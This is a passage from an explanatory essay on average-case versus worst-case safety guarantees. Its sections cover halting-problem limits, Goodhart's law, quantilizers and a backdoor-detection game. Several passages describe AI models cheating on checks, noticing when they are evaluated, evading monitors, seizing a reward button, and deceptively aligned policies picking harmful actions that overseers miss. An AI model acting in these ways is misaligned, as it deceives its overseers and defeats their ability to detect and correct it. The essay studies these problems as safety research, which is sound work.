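| All text files, read as C++ | The file doesn't compile | Solvable for almost all |
| SpaciousC++ files | The program halts at once | Solvable for almost all |
| C++ programs without comments, each with an input file | A short program with a long input | Every tester fails on a share that does not vanish |

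Valmari excludes comments from the last row because they would otherwise make up much of a typical long program. The last of the five rows is the closest to what programmers do, and the average-case reply fails in that row.

### Machines on which trivial programs cannot take over

Calude and Desfontaines show that either result is easy to produce. Suppose every whole number is a program in some language V. In a new language, the number x runs V's program y if x = y², and otherwise outputs 0 and stops. The new language can still express every program that V can, but only 1,000 of the first million numbers are squares, so a tester that answers "halts" for all the others is right for at least 99.9% of the million.

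They also construct a language as expressive as V in which copies of V's first program take up half of all numbers, copies of the second a quarter, and so on. Any set containing almost all numbers then includes a copy of every program. An algorithm that solved the halting problem on such a set would solve it for every program, which Turing proved impossible.

A meaningful statement about "most programs" therefore needs a restriction on the language. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic Algorithms for Halting Problem and Optimal Machines Revisited*, use one from algorithmic information theory, the study of how briefly a program can describe something. They treat a language as a machine U that takes a string of bits, the program, and either outputs another string or runs forever. Let C_U(x) be the length of the shortest program that makes U output x. The machine U is optimal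 if, for every other machine V, there is a constant c such that

C_U(x) ≤ C_V(x) + c for every x.

An optimal language's shortest description of anything is at most a fixed number of bits longer than any other language's. The language of squares fails this test because it turns a 100-bit program into one of about 200 bits and a 1,000-bit program into one of about 2,000 bits. SpaciousC++ fails too, because it doubles the length of every program. Trivial programs can crowd out the rest only if the others keep getting longer, and optimality rules that out.

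For any optimal machine, Bienvenu and colleagues consider all programs of up to n bits, and count an error whenever an algorithm gives the wrong answer about halting or none at all. They prove that:

- for every algorithm, the share of errors stays above some positive number at all large n, though the number may depend on the algorithm;
- there is also a single positive number ε, the same for all algorithms, such that every algorithm's share of errors gets at least arbitrarily close to ε at infinitely many n;
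- some algorithms nevertheless have a share of errors as small as desired at infinitely many other n.

The proof uses H, the number of programs of up to n bits that halt. Anyone who knows H can run all programs of up to n bits in parallel until H of them have halted, since the rest never will. This gives a list of everything these programs can output, and hence a string that none of them outputs. If H had a description much shorter than n bits, that string would have one too, which is a contradiction. So describing H takes about n bits.

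Suppose n is 1,000 and a short algorithm errs on one program in 2^100. Counting its "halts" answers gives H with an error of at most about 2^900, and correcting that error takes about 900 bits. H would then have a description about 100 bits shorter than is possible. The algorithm therefore can't be that accurate unless its own program contains the missing bits, for example in a table of known answers.

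The first two results still hold for randomized algorithms, whose error rate Bienvenu and colleagues define over both the random program and the coin tosses. We can simulate such an algorithm for all outcomes of the coin tosses and add up the probabilities of a "halts" answer, which again gives an estimate of H. If the algorithm instead tosses its coins once and reuses the outcomes for every program, it has a positive chance of an error rate that comes arbitrarily close to zero at infinitely many lengths. But for a small enough ε, it has no chance of keeping the error rate below ε at all large lengths.

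Suppose a safety check may answer "don't know" but must never be wrong. Whether it can leave only a few programs undecided depends on which optimal machine runs them. It can't if the machine is "effectively optimal", meaning that a procedure that always finishes can translate programs from any other language into the machine's own with at most a fixed number of extra bits. Every error-free check then leaves at least a certain nonzero share of programs undecided, and this minimum is the same for all checks.

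These theorems show that the share of errors doesn't vanish, but not that it is large. For example, an optimal machine could run only programs that start with ten zeros and halt immediately on all others. This adds ten bits to each useful program, so the machine is still optimal, but a tester can be right about more than 99.9% of programs by always answering "halts". Programmers also don't write software by drawing random bits. The theorems therefore refute the general claim that hard programs are negligibly rare, but leave open how often a checker would fail on programs that people write.

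### The universal distribution

D can weight all programs of a given length equally, or it can give simple cases more weight. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x, in a language where no program is the beginning of another. The universal distribution gives x a probability proportional to 2^(−K(x)), which is roughly how often a universal computer outputs x if its program comes from coin tosses. A string of a million zeros has a short program, so its probability is fairly high, while a typical sequence of a million coin tosses has a probability of roughly 2^(−1,000,000). Ray Solomonoff introduced the idea in 1964 to predict sequences, and step five covers the errors in such predictions.

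Someone who knows only that some computer program generates the cases might choose the universal distribution as D, but a low average under it is hardly easier to guarantee than a low worst case. The choice is appealing because for every computable distribution P there is a constant c such that the universal probability of x is at least P(x)/c, so nothing that is likely under P is extremely unlikely under the universal distribution. Li and Vitanyi (1992) proved in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity* that for any fixed algorithm that halts on every input, the average running time under this distribution on inputs of length n is at least a constant fraction of the longest running time.

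The proof starts by running the algorithm on every input of length n to find the one that takes longest. The phrase "the first input of length n on which this algorithm is slowest" therefore describes that input completely, and apart from n itself, the phrase takes the same number of bits at every length. So the slowest input receives at least a fixed share of the probability at each length, and the average running time is at least that share of the maximum.

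Li and Vitanyi's example is Quicksort, a common method for sorting lists. The number of steps it takes to sort n items is proportional to n log n on average if all orders are equally likely, but to n² if the list is already sorted or nearly so. For a million items, that is about 20 million steps compared with a trillion. Sorted lists are rare among random orders but have very short descriptions, so the average under the universal distribution is also proportional to n². Li and Vitanyi report that because sorted lists are also common in practice, programmers tend to choose other algorithms or a randomized version of Quicksort, which replaces a random-case guarantee with a for-each one.

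The constant fraction can be tiny because it shrinks exponentially with the length of the description. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) estimate that the fraction in a similar theorem about search could be around 2^(−100) for an algorithm with a 100-bit description. If a sorting algorithm's worst lists had a share that small, and all other lists took n log n steps, the worst lists would dominate the average only for lists of more than about 10^32 items. Li and Vitanyi's theorem is therefore a strong warning for Quicksort, whose bad cases are simple, but the warning weakens as the bad cases take more bits to describe.

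Nobody can compute the universal distribution exactly, so one might object that no real source of cases follows it. *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions* (Antunes and Fortnow, 2005) studies a version that limits how long the programs may run. Under an assumption about which problems are computationally hard, the paper shows that a distribution of this kind can be sampled efficiently and is universal among all distributions that can be sampled efficiently.

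The same reasoning applies to agents. Lattimore and Hutter's environment defeats an agent by running the agent's own program, so describing the environment takes only that program and a few fixed instructions. A universal distribution over environments therefore gives it a probability of at least about 2^(−L), where L is the length of the agent's program in bits. A preference for simple environments doesn't rule out the bad one, although the bound is tiny if the agent's program is long. It is an open conjecture that an agent with limited computing power, facing a universal distribution, should plan roughly as if the environment were the worst possible. If that is true, an average-case standard with a broad enough D would require much the same behaviour as the worst-case standard it was meant to replace.

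### Impossibility results that are already averages

The no-free-lunch theorems are already about averages. In the original 1997 version, an algorithm looks for the highest value of an unknown function on a finite set of points and never checks the same point twice. Every algorithm performs the same when averaged over all possible functions with equal weight. As Everitt and colleagues point out, a method that climbs towards higher values then takes as long on average to find the maximum as one that descends. Igel and Toussaint showed that the result holds exactly when any two functions with the same values in a different order are equally likely.

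Choosing a different distribution over functions can answer a no-free-lunch theorem, but merely weakening "every case" to "on average" cannot. If all functions are equally likely, the values seen so far are no evidence about the rest. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years, which under the uniform distribution is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real learning problems share a lot of structure, and that neural networks favour the same kind.

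This reply has to meet the same standard as any other average-case guarantee, and simplicity alone is not enough. Everitt and colleagues show that some search algorithms do outperform others under the universal distribution. But they prove that, for every algorithm, the expected number of checks needed to find the maximum still grows in proportion to the number of points. Functions that are 0 everywhere except at a single point cause this growth. On a million points, specifying where that point is takes only about 20 bits, compared with about a million bits for a typical function with values 0 and 1. But if the point is equally likely to be anywhere, every algorithm needs about 500,000 checks on average to find it. The constant of proportionality may again be very small, so one algorithm can still be far better than another in practice.

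Researchers in voting theory have shown that an impossibility result can hold in the average case as well as the worst case. Suppose voters each rank the candidates, and a rule picks the winner. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to any rule under which at least three candidates can win and no single voter always decides the outcome. Every such rule has at least one set of rankings in which some voter can get a better result by voting dishonestly. This would matter little if such opportunities were extremely rare.

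Friedgut, Kalai, Keller and Nisan showed that for three candidates they are not. Suppose every ranking is equally likely for each voter, and a rule is ε-far from being safe, meaning that one would have to change its winner in at least a share ε of cases to make manipulation impossible. The probability that some voter can manipulate is then at least Cε⁶/n for some constant C. *The Geometry of Manipulation* (2009) extended the result to four or more candidates for rules that treat all candidates alike. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed that condition and proved a lower bound of

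ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ k¹⁶⁶).

This bound matters in theory because it shrinks only polynomially as the numbers of voters and candidates grow, so no reasonable rule can have an exponentially small risk. But the bound is too small to be useful for a small election. With 100 voters, three candidates and an ε of 0.1, it is about 10^(−267). The original theorem already gives a far better bound, since it guarantees that at least one of the roughly 6 × 10^77 possible sets of rankings is open to manipulation. The new bound overtakes the original theorem's only at about 400 voters. Mossel and Rácz say that their bounds are not tight and that they did not try to optimize them. For three candidates, the earlier bound gives C times one in 100 million.

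The result also depends on D, and real voters' preferences tend to resemble each other's rather than being random. It still undermines one popular defence against manipulation. In 1989 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested using voting rules under which a successful manipulation is computationally hard to find. But they meant hard in the worst case, so manipulation could still be easy in most elections. Mossel and Rácz show that a voter who randomly reorders four neighbouring candidates on the ballot succeeds with a probability that is at least polynomial in the same sense. People who rely on a problem's difficulty for protection need it to be hard in the typical case, which worst-case hardness doesn't guarantee.

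### The designer chooses the program

One reply to the halting problem doesn't require a distribution over programs. Turing's theorem rules out a single method that decides halting for every program, but a designer only needs to know whether one program halts, and can choose one that is easy to analyse.

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply Turing's theorem to AI safety. They consider a procedure that would decide, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm humans. A program that runs a harmless computation and then does something harmful causes harm exactly when the computation halts, so a procedure that could always predict harm would also solve the halting problem. They conclude that no algorithm can contain every possible superintelligence, and that the best possible result is an "arbitrarily small, yet positive,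 error rate". Even this is too optimistic, at least for halting, if programs are random inputs to an optimal machine, because Bienvenu and colleagues showed that no algorithm can keep its error rate below a certain level at every program length.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept the theorem but stress that it concerns arbitrary programs. They propose building AI systems from components that provably halt and combining them only in ways that preserve this property. A standard neural network, for example, always halts because it performs a fixed number of simple operations for each input. If a "judge" function could determine whether any given output is acceptable for a given input, one could establish whether the network's outputs are always acceptable by checking every possible input. But for inputs of only 100 bits,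 this would take about 40 trillion years at a billion checks per second.

Their more practical proposal is a filter. The judge examines each output as the network produces it, and the system replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless default. Every output the system releases is therefore acceptable to the judge. This is a worst-case guarantee, so it doesn't matter which inputs are typical or who selects them. It also covers networks whose behaviour nobody understands, as long as they halt.

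The guarantee has several costs:

- The system is less useful whenever it gives the default answer, and it has to run the judge every time.
- The guarantee covers single outputs. An agent that calls a network over and over may never stop, and a series of individually acceptable outputs could still do harm together.
- To restore halting, Melo and colleagues limit the number of steps or force the system into one of a few final states, perhaps 32, that specialists can inspect. This limits what the agent can do over time. Even so, the run time they give as an example of a tractable limit, 2^80 steps, would take about 38 million years at a billion steps per second.
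- Halting only makes it possible in principle to decide whether the system is aligned. It doesn't make the system aligned.

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that a superintelligence can't be limited to a restricted class of programs, because a machine able to help with epidemics or poverty needs a fully general programming language and the state of the world as its input. But a program can be simple to analyse even if its language also allows intractable ones, and programmers do prove facts about individual programs in general-purpose languages. Alfonseca and colleagues are right, though, that a restricted class has to include systems that people want.

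The main difficulty is then building the judge, which Melo and colleagues assume rather than construct. A judge for moves in a board game is simple to write, but if the outputs can include code that someone will run, the judge has to decide whether arbitrary code is harmful, which Alfonseca and colleagues proved impossible. A judge that always halts must therefore approve some harmful code or reject some harmless code. A cautious designer would reject all code that comes without a proof of safety, which limits the system's usefulness to code it can prove safe.

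## Step three: ask who or what selects the case

Even if we describe typical cases accurately, we still don't know which case the agent will face. Whoever or whatever selects that case may favour the rare ones where the agent fails. A random pick from the million plans was almost always safe, while a search for the highest score always ended in disaster. The third step is to identify what selects the case and give evidence for that identification.

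### Five selectors

The table starts with the selector that leaves a typical-case guarantee intact and ends with the one that voids it. The middle column gives the risk for the million plans.

| Selector | Risk of disaster | Evidence that it is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1 in 100,000 | Failures occur at the predicted rate, and changing the agent doesn't change the mix of cases |
| A careful designer | Depends on the designer's checks | A record, written in advance, of which plans the designer excluded and why |
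| A training process indifferent to harm | The share of disastrous plans among those that training tends to produce | Repeated training runs fail at a steady rate, wherever the safety checks are |
| An optimizer of a proxy | Up to 100% | Failures are more common among the highest scores, and a wider search makes them more common still |
| An adversary that knows the agent | 100% if a single disastrous plan is within reach | Failures move to the next gap after each repair, or occur mainly where nobody is checking |

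The figure proved for D applies as it stands only when chance selects the case. *Optimization Amplifies* has an example from arithmetic. The number 82,000 contains only 0s and 1s when written in base 2, 3, 4 or 5, and when the essay appeared in 2018 it was an open problem whether any larger number also has this property in base 6. A number with only 0s and 1s in base 6 has about 11% more digits in base 5, and each of those should have a 2/5 probability of being a 0 or a 1. The chance of success therefore shrinks quickly with length. People had already checked all numbers up to 2,000 digits, so the estimated chance that any longer number works is less than 1 in 10^100. Nothing picks numbers to make this estimate fail, so Garrabrant advises anyone who wants the right answer, rather than a proof, to trust it.

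Individually unlikely failures can still add up to a large risk. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* describes a terrorist who poisons an AI system's training data after joining the team that labels it. That is unlikely, but there may be a hundred other scenarios about as plausible. If each had an independent 1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 63%.

When a careful designer selects the cases, the guarantee comes from the designer's checks, and D hardly matters. A programmer who writes only programs that provably halt doesn't need to know how many random programs halt. The designer has to record exclusions before the results come in, because someone who quietly drops failed cases afterwards ends up with an equally clean list.

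Two experiments can help identify the other three. The first is to widen the search tenfold and keep everything else the same. If failures become more common, the system is probably optimizing a flawed proxy. The next is to move the safety checks without telling the system. If the failures move to unchecked places, something is responding to the checks. A low failure rate is much weaker evidence against an adversary than against the other selectors, because an adversary that expects a check has a reason to behave well during it.

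### Rare policies and rare actions

When developers train an AI agent, the training process selects a policy, and the policy then selects actions. Shlegeris thinks alignment researchers often confuse arguments about these two selectors, and admits to having made this mistake.

Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its errors. It isn't an adversary, so if half of the policies it might find are aligned, meaning that they pursue what their developers want, the chance of getting an aligned one is 50%. A dangerous policy does no harm if training never produces it. Hubinger and colleagues have argued that training has more paths to deceptive alignment, in which a policy only pretends to be aligned, than to robust alignment. Shlegeris reads this as a claim about how often training produces each kind of policy, so objections to it should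 address that distribution.

A misaligned policy, by contrast, searches for harmful actions that its overseers will miss. Anyone who calls such an action far-fetched has to show that the policy isn't searching for it, that it doesn't exist, or that it is too hard to find.

Suppose that 1 in 100 training runs produces a misaligned policy, and that 10 of a million possible actions are both disastrous and invisible to the overseers. If a misaligned policy picks an action at random, the overall risk is 1 in 10 million. But if it can reliably find one of the ten, the risk is 1 in 100, which is 100,000 times higher. In that case, halving the share of misaligned policies halves the risk, while blocking nine of the ten actions hardly changes it, because the policy can use the tenth. The best way to reduce the risk may therefore be to avoid producing misaligned policies.

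Training is neutral with respect to harm only if developers don't select among its results. Suppose that of 1,000 possible policies, 90 are aligned and pass a safety test, 900 fail it openly, and 10 are misaligned but always pass. A policy drawn at random has a 1% chance of being one of those ten. If a developer treats passing as a proxy for alignment and keeps training until a policy passes, the result is one of the 100 that can pass, and the chance rises to 10%. The test removes most of the bad policies but makes the remaining ones ten times as likely to be selected.

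### Four ways a proxy goes wrong

Selecting for a proxy can make a tiny error decisive. *Optimization Amplifies* considers a million random numbers between 0 and 1. If someone picks whichever of the first ten is farthest from 0.499, the result is about as likely to be near 0 as near 1. Changing the reference point to 0.501 lowers the chance of picking a number from the upper half only slightly, from about 51% to 49%. If they pick from all million numbers, the same change lowers that chance from almost 100% to almost zero. Someone who tried only ten numbers might conclude that an error of 0.002 in the reference point is harmless.

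Goodhart's law describes the general problem that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Demski and Garrabrant distinguish four forms of the law, which tend to appear one after another as optimization gets stronger.

The first form, regressional, requires only that the score correlate imperfectly with true quality. Height correlates with basketball ability, but a team picked purely for height will play worse than the general trend predicts. The usual remedy is to estimate true quality from the score. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, true quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the score is the true quality plus or minus 10, with equal probability. A candidate with a score of 10 almost certainly has a true quality of 0, since the alternative is 20. A candidate with a score of −8 almost certainly has a true quality of 2, and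 is the better choice despite the lower score. This correction works only if the assumed distribution is right, and it is often too hard to calculate.

In the causal form, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. For example, people carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying one doesn't make it rain.

The extremal form appears when optimization reaches cases outside the range in which the correlation held. Suppose an AI system's designers press a button to reward it. Most actions that earn a reward do so by pleasing the designers, but the highest-scoring plans may involve seizing the button. Weak optimization may never reach such plans, so it may not reveal the problem. A good enough prior distribution would solve this problem too, but Demski and Garrabrant doubt that any prior can reliably account for the faults of proposals that a powerful search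 has optimized to score well under that same prior. Quantilizers, which step four covers, limit the damage by choosing at random among the better options.

A perfectly specified goal would not remove the problem entirely. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) points out that errors of approximation, estimation and optimization keep a trained model from fully satisfying its objective, so what the model pursues is still something of a proxy. Developers also still train models on flawed tests. The startup Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat to pass a check instead of doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of the models tested, and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Even at 0.8%, an agent with 100 independent opportunities to cheat has a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

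In the adversarial form, another agent manipulates the proxy. That agent may be a person or a rival system, but the search itself can also produce one, because a large and rich enough space of options contains some that carry out adversarial strategies. Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why this form is the hardest to observe while optimization is weak.

A small search is unlikely to include an adversarial option. If one option in a million is adversarial, a search through 1,000 random options includes one only 0.1% of the time, and even 100 such searches have a 90% chance of including none. A search through ten million options will almost certainly include at least one. We should therefore expect small searches to find no adversarial options whether or not the large search is safe.

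The other reason is that an adversary has no incentive to start manipulating until testing is over, which matters if AI models can tell tests from use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study that compared six OpenAI models' behaviour on a safety test with their behaviour in roughly comparable real use. The models' written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of the test cases, but in only 5% to 24% of the real ones. The models did 10 to 37 percentage points worse on the test, so a test can also make a model look less safe than it is in use. Monitoring models during use may not solve the problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, from the institute's tests of models before deployment, that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system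 are weakening.

### The backdoor game

A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a program misbehave on a particular input, the trigger. In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed that someone can plant a backdoor in a machine-learning model that no efficient method can detect by examining the model alone. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task, which is to recognize the trigger when it arrives. Their game works as follows:

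1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D over inputs and an original function f from a class of functions that answer 0 or 1.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of inputs under D.
4. The defender receives either f with a fresh random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which. The defender can read the function's full description and draw more inputs from D.

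The defender wins half the time by guessing. How much better it can do depends on the class's VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For example, if each function outputs 1 on exactly one input, the VC dimension is 1, because no function outputs 1 on two inputs.

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability 1/2 or 1 minus roughly a constant times dε, whichever is larger. The defender can therefore win almost always if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

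The winning method checks whether the function's answer on the suspicious input fits its answers elsewhere. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, notes the function's answers, and uses only these to predict the answer on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times with fresh inputs and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer, the defender reports a backdoor. Since f and f* rarely differ, at least four out of five samples contain no input where they differ. Most of the predictions are therefore based on answers the original function would also give, even if the defender holds the altered one.

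With enough votes, the proof gives a failure probability of at most about 15dε. For a VC dimension d of 10 and an ε of 1 in 100,000, each sample has about 20,000 inputs, and the defender wins at least 99.8% of the time. With an ε of 1 in 1,000, the guaranteed win rate falls to 85%. If ε is as large as 1/d, the attacker can essentially use d equally likely inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible. The attacker starts with a random pattern and changes only the answer on the trigger, so the other answers contain no information about the right answer there.

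All of this depends on the trigger being random and on the attacker choosing f before seeing it. Suppose each lock in a class opens for exactly one of a million equally likely codes. To plant a backdoor for a random trigger x*, the attacker has to replace the original lock with one that opens for x*. The defender only needs to try the code that came with the lock. A random code opens the original lock one time in a million, so if the lock opens, it is almost certainly the replacement.

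If the attacker chooses the trigger, they can pick x* at random, use the lock that opens for x* as the original, and replace it with one that opens for some other random code, so that the altered lock fails to open for x*. Whichever lock the defender receives opens for a random code, and the code that comes with it is also random. The two situations have the same distribution, so no method can distinguish them better than a coin toss, even though the locks differ on only two codes in a million and the VC dimension is 1. Christiano and colleagues use this construction to explain why the attacker must not see the trigger before choosing f, and an attacker who chooses the trigger has at least as much freedom as one who sees it first.

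Even a random trigger doesn't guarantee a practical defence, because the exact voting method takes exponential time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against general circuits of moderate size, since the attacker can hide the change by scrambling the circuit. For some simpler classes, reading the function works well. A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, and if a backdoor affects very few inputs, the trigger must pass through unusually many questions in either the original or the altered tree. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, at most about one random input in a million reaches an endpoint 30 questions deep. A defender who rejects such inputs will seldom reject a harmless one, and needs to run the tree only once.

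Christiano and colleagues designed the game as an analogy for deceptive alignment. D is the training distribution, f is a fully cooperative model, and f* is one that behaves the same except on certain inputs that are rare in training. They say the analogy fails because the game restricts the attacker by drawing the trigger at random, while a deceptive model's triggers come from its architecture and training, and might include any sign that training is over. A defence that learns from samples is also questionable here, because a similar learning process produced the deception. The authors have more hope for methods that, like the one for decision trees, examine how the model reaches its answer. Real developers also have access to the whole training process, which the game's defender lacks.

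### Guarantees over a set of distributions

If the evidence doesn't identify the selector, one can prove a worst-case guarantee over a set of distributions, one for each selector that seems possible. This is an ordinary average-case guarantee if the set contains a single distribution, and a guarantee for every case if it contains all distributions.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, is a theory of agents that reason in this way. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives upper and lower bounds on regret for an agent that repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend the approach to a much wider range of problems. A model M assigns to each action a not one probability distribution over outcomes but a convex set of them, M(a), meaning that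 the set also contains every mixture of its members. In each round, nature picks any distribution from the set, and it may base its choice on everything that has happened so far. The value of an action is its expected reward under the worst distribution in its set:

value of a under M = min over μ in M(a) of E[reward], with the outcome drawn from μ

Suppose a courier delivers one parcel a day and can take either of two routes. Depending on the other drivers, the probability of arriving on time is between 40% and 95% on route A, and between 60% and 70% on route B. Someone who replaced each range with its midpoint would choose A, at 67.5% against 65%. Under the worst distribution, the probability is 40% for A and 60% for B, so the courier should take B. Over 10,000 days, that guarantees an expected total of at least 6,000 on-time parcels, whatever the other drivers do within those limits.

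At the start, the agent knows only that the true model belongs to a given class. Appel and Kosoy define regret as what the best action under the true model guarantees over T rounds, minus what the agent earns on average over those rounds in the least favourable environment the model allows. For an agent that acts in repeated episodes of H steps, with S possible states and A actions, they prove a bound of about H√(S³AT) over T episodes, leaving out logarithmic factors. An earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Running a hundred times as many episodes reduces the bound on average regret per episode to a tenth under the new result, and to a little over a fifth under the old one. But the new bound grows faster with the number of states. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, it becomes the tighter of the two only after roughly 400 million episodes, if constants and logarithms are ignored.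 The algorithm is also too slow to be practical, and the 2025 paper leaves open whether a fast one can achieve regret that grows as √T here.

The bounds are possible partly because Appel and Kosoy compare the agent with the guaranteed value rather than with the best action in hindsight. In some problems of this kind, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Under their comparison, an agent can have no regret and still earn very little if the set is so wide that nothing better is guaranteed. This is less of a drawback when nature turns out to be mild. If the class also contains a narrower model in which route A is never below 80%, and the real traffic fits that model, the courier's average will approach at least 80% without anyone specifying in advance which model applies.

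The guarantee requires the true selector to stay within the sets of at least one model in the class. This is easier to satisfy than the usual requirement that the class contain an exact description of the environment, which is hopeless for an agent much smaller than its world. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements fairly well, but only a set of distributions is realistic for the people around it, whose behaviour may depend on what it did earlier. Their example of an AI system that manages investments includes traders who learn from its past behaviour to profit at its expense.

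Past data can show that a set is too narrow, but not that it is wide enough. If route B succeeds on only 500 of 1,000 days, the courier's lower limit of 60% is almost certainly wrong. If it succeeds on 650, the data are consistent with the limit, but also with an adversary who plans to block the route from day 1,001. To cover that adversary, the courier would have to lower the limit for route B to zero, which would leave no guarantee on that route.

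## Step four: calculate how much selection the guarantee survives

A low failure rate under the base distribution may still give a useful guarantee after selection if the selection is weak enough, and the fourth step is to calculate how weak it must be. This takes a single multiplication for some selectors, but for others, including a common way of training language models, the usual measure of selection strength gives a much weaker guarantee.

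### The density-ratio bound

Let P be the base distribution and Q the distribution after selection. The density ratio of an outcome x is Q(x)/P(x), the factor by which selection changes its probability. If no outcome has a ratio above M, then for any set of outcomes A,

Q(A) = Σ Q(x) ≤ M · Σ P(x) = M · P(A), with both sums over the outcomes in A.

An event with probability p under P therefore has probability at most Mp after selection. Similarly, the average of any nonnegative loss grows at most M-fold. Using these bounds doesn't require knowing which outcomes are bad, only how rare they are under P. But if the bad outcomes are exactly the ones that selection favours most, the risk reaches Mp, so M and p alone can't give a better bound.

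M is easy to find for several common kinds of selection:

- If the selector keeps the top fraction q of outcomes and picks one at random, each outcome it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely, so M = 1/q.
- In best-of-n sampling, the selector draws n outcomes from P and keeps the one with the highest score. A bad outcome can win only if it is among the n draws, which has a probability of at most np, so M = n.
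- One bit of selection halves the set of options. After k bits, one option in 2^k is left, so M = 2^k.

Suppose one outcome in a million is disastrous.

| Selection | M | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Top 10% | 10 | At most 1 in 100,000 |
| Top 0.1%, or best of 1,000 | 1,000 | At most 1 in 1,000 |
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | No guarantee |

In the earlier example of ten disastrous plans in a million, a search for the single best plan has an M of 1,000,000 and a bound of 10, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. An agent that picked at random from the thousand highest-scoring plans would have at most a 1% risk of disaster, even if all ten disastrous plans were among them. The developer in step three who accepted only the one policy in ten that passed a safety test raised the risk of misalignment from 1% to 10%, the most that an M of 10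 allows.

Under the bound, the largest acceptable M is the tolerated risk divided by p. If p is one in a million and the tolerated risk is 1%, M can be as high as 10,000, or about 13 bits of selection. But p is hard to know. To be 95% confident that p is at most one in a million, a tester needs about three million independent draws from P without a failure. After only 30,000 such draws, p could still be 1 in 10,000, which lowers the limit on M to 100, or less than seven bits.

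### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, designed an agent around this bound. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the design, which Taylor called a quantilizer. It works as follows:

1. Choose a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them.
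2. Rank the actions by their expected score.
3. Keep the best actions that together make up a share q of the base distribution.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its base probability.

If q is 1, the agent imitates the person. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer limited to actions the person might take.

Suppose each action a also has a hidden cost c(a) ≥ 0 that the score leaves out. Since M is 1/q, Taylor's theorem on cost follows directly:

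average cost of the quantilizer ≤ (average cost under the base distribution) / q.

An agent that picks from the top 10% therefore has at most 10 times the average hidden cost of the person it imitates, and one that picks from the top 1% has at most 100 times that cost.

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer has the highest average score of any strategy that stays within the cost limit for every possible cost function. Such a strategy can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, because the entire hidden cost might fall on that action and exceed the limit. The quantilizer scores highest because it gives the best actions all the extra probability this constraint allows.

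For example, take ten equally likely actions with scores from 1 to 10 and a hidden cost that averages 1.

| Strategy | Average score | Largest possible average cost | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate (q = 1) | 5.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| q = 1/2 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| q = 1/5 | 9.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Always take the best action (q = 1/10) | 10 | 10 | 0 |

This optimality result assumes the worst-case cost function. A designer who knows something about which actions have high costs can do better, for instance by removing the dangerous ones first.

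### When a quantilizer gives the best guarantee

The theorem treats everything the score leaves out as harm. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, drops this assumption and models the true value of an action as its score plus a hidden part that may be positive or negative. Carey assumes only that the hidden part averages at least −k over the human demonstrations that serve as the base distribution. The best strategy then depends on how large the hidden part can be.

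| Hidden part | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Losses of any size, but limited gains | Quantilize |
| Gains of any size, but limited losses | Either imitate or maximize, whichever guarantees more |
| Gains and losses of any size | Imitate |

Hidden gains are a problem because a quantilizer may stop producing them. Suppose a clinic scores its doctors by how many patients they see, and one doctor occasionally prevents a disaster by chatting with patients. A system that imitates only the doctor's highest-scoring days will chat less. The hidden gains on low-scoring days may also have offset hidden losses on high-scoring days, so an acceptable average across all days doesn't show that the high-scoring days were acceptable. If no action has a hidden gain above c, the guarantee falls by c(1 − q)/q. In the ten-action example with q = 1/2, a c of 1 lowers the guaranteed result from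 6 to 5.

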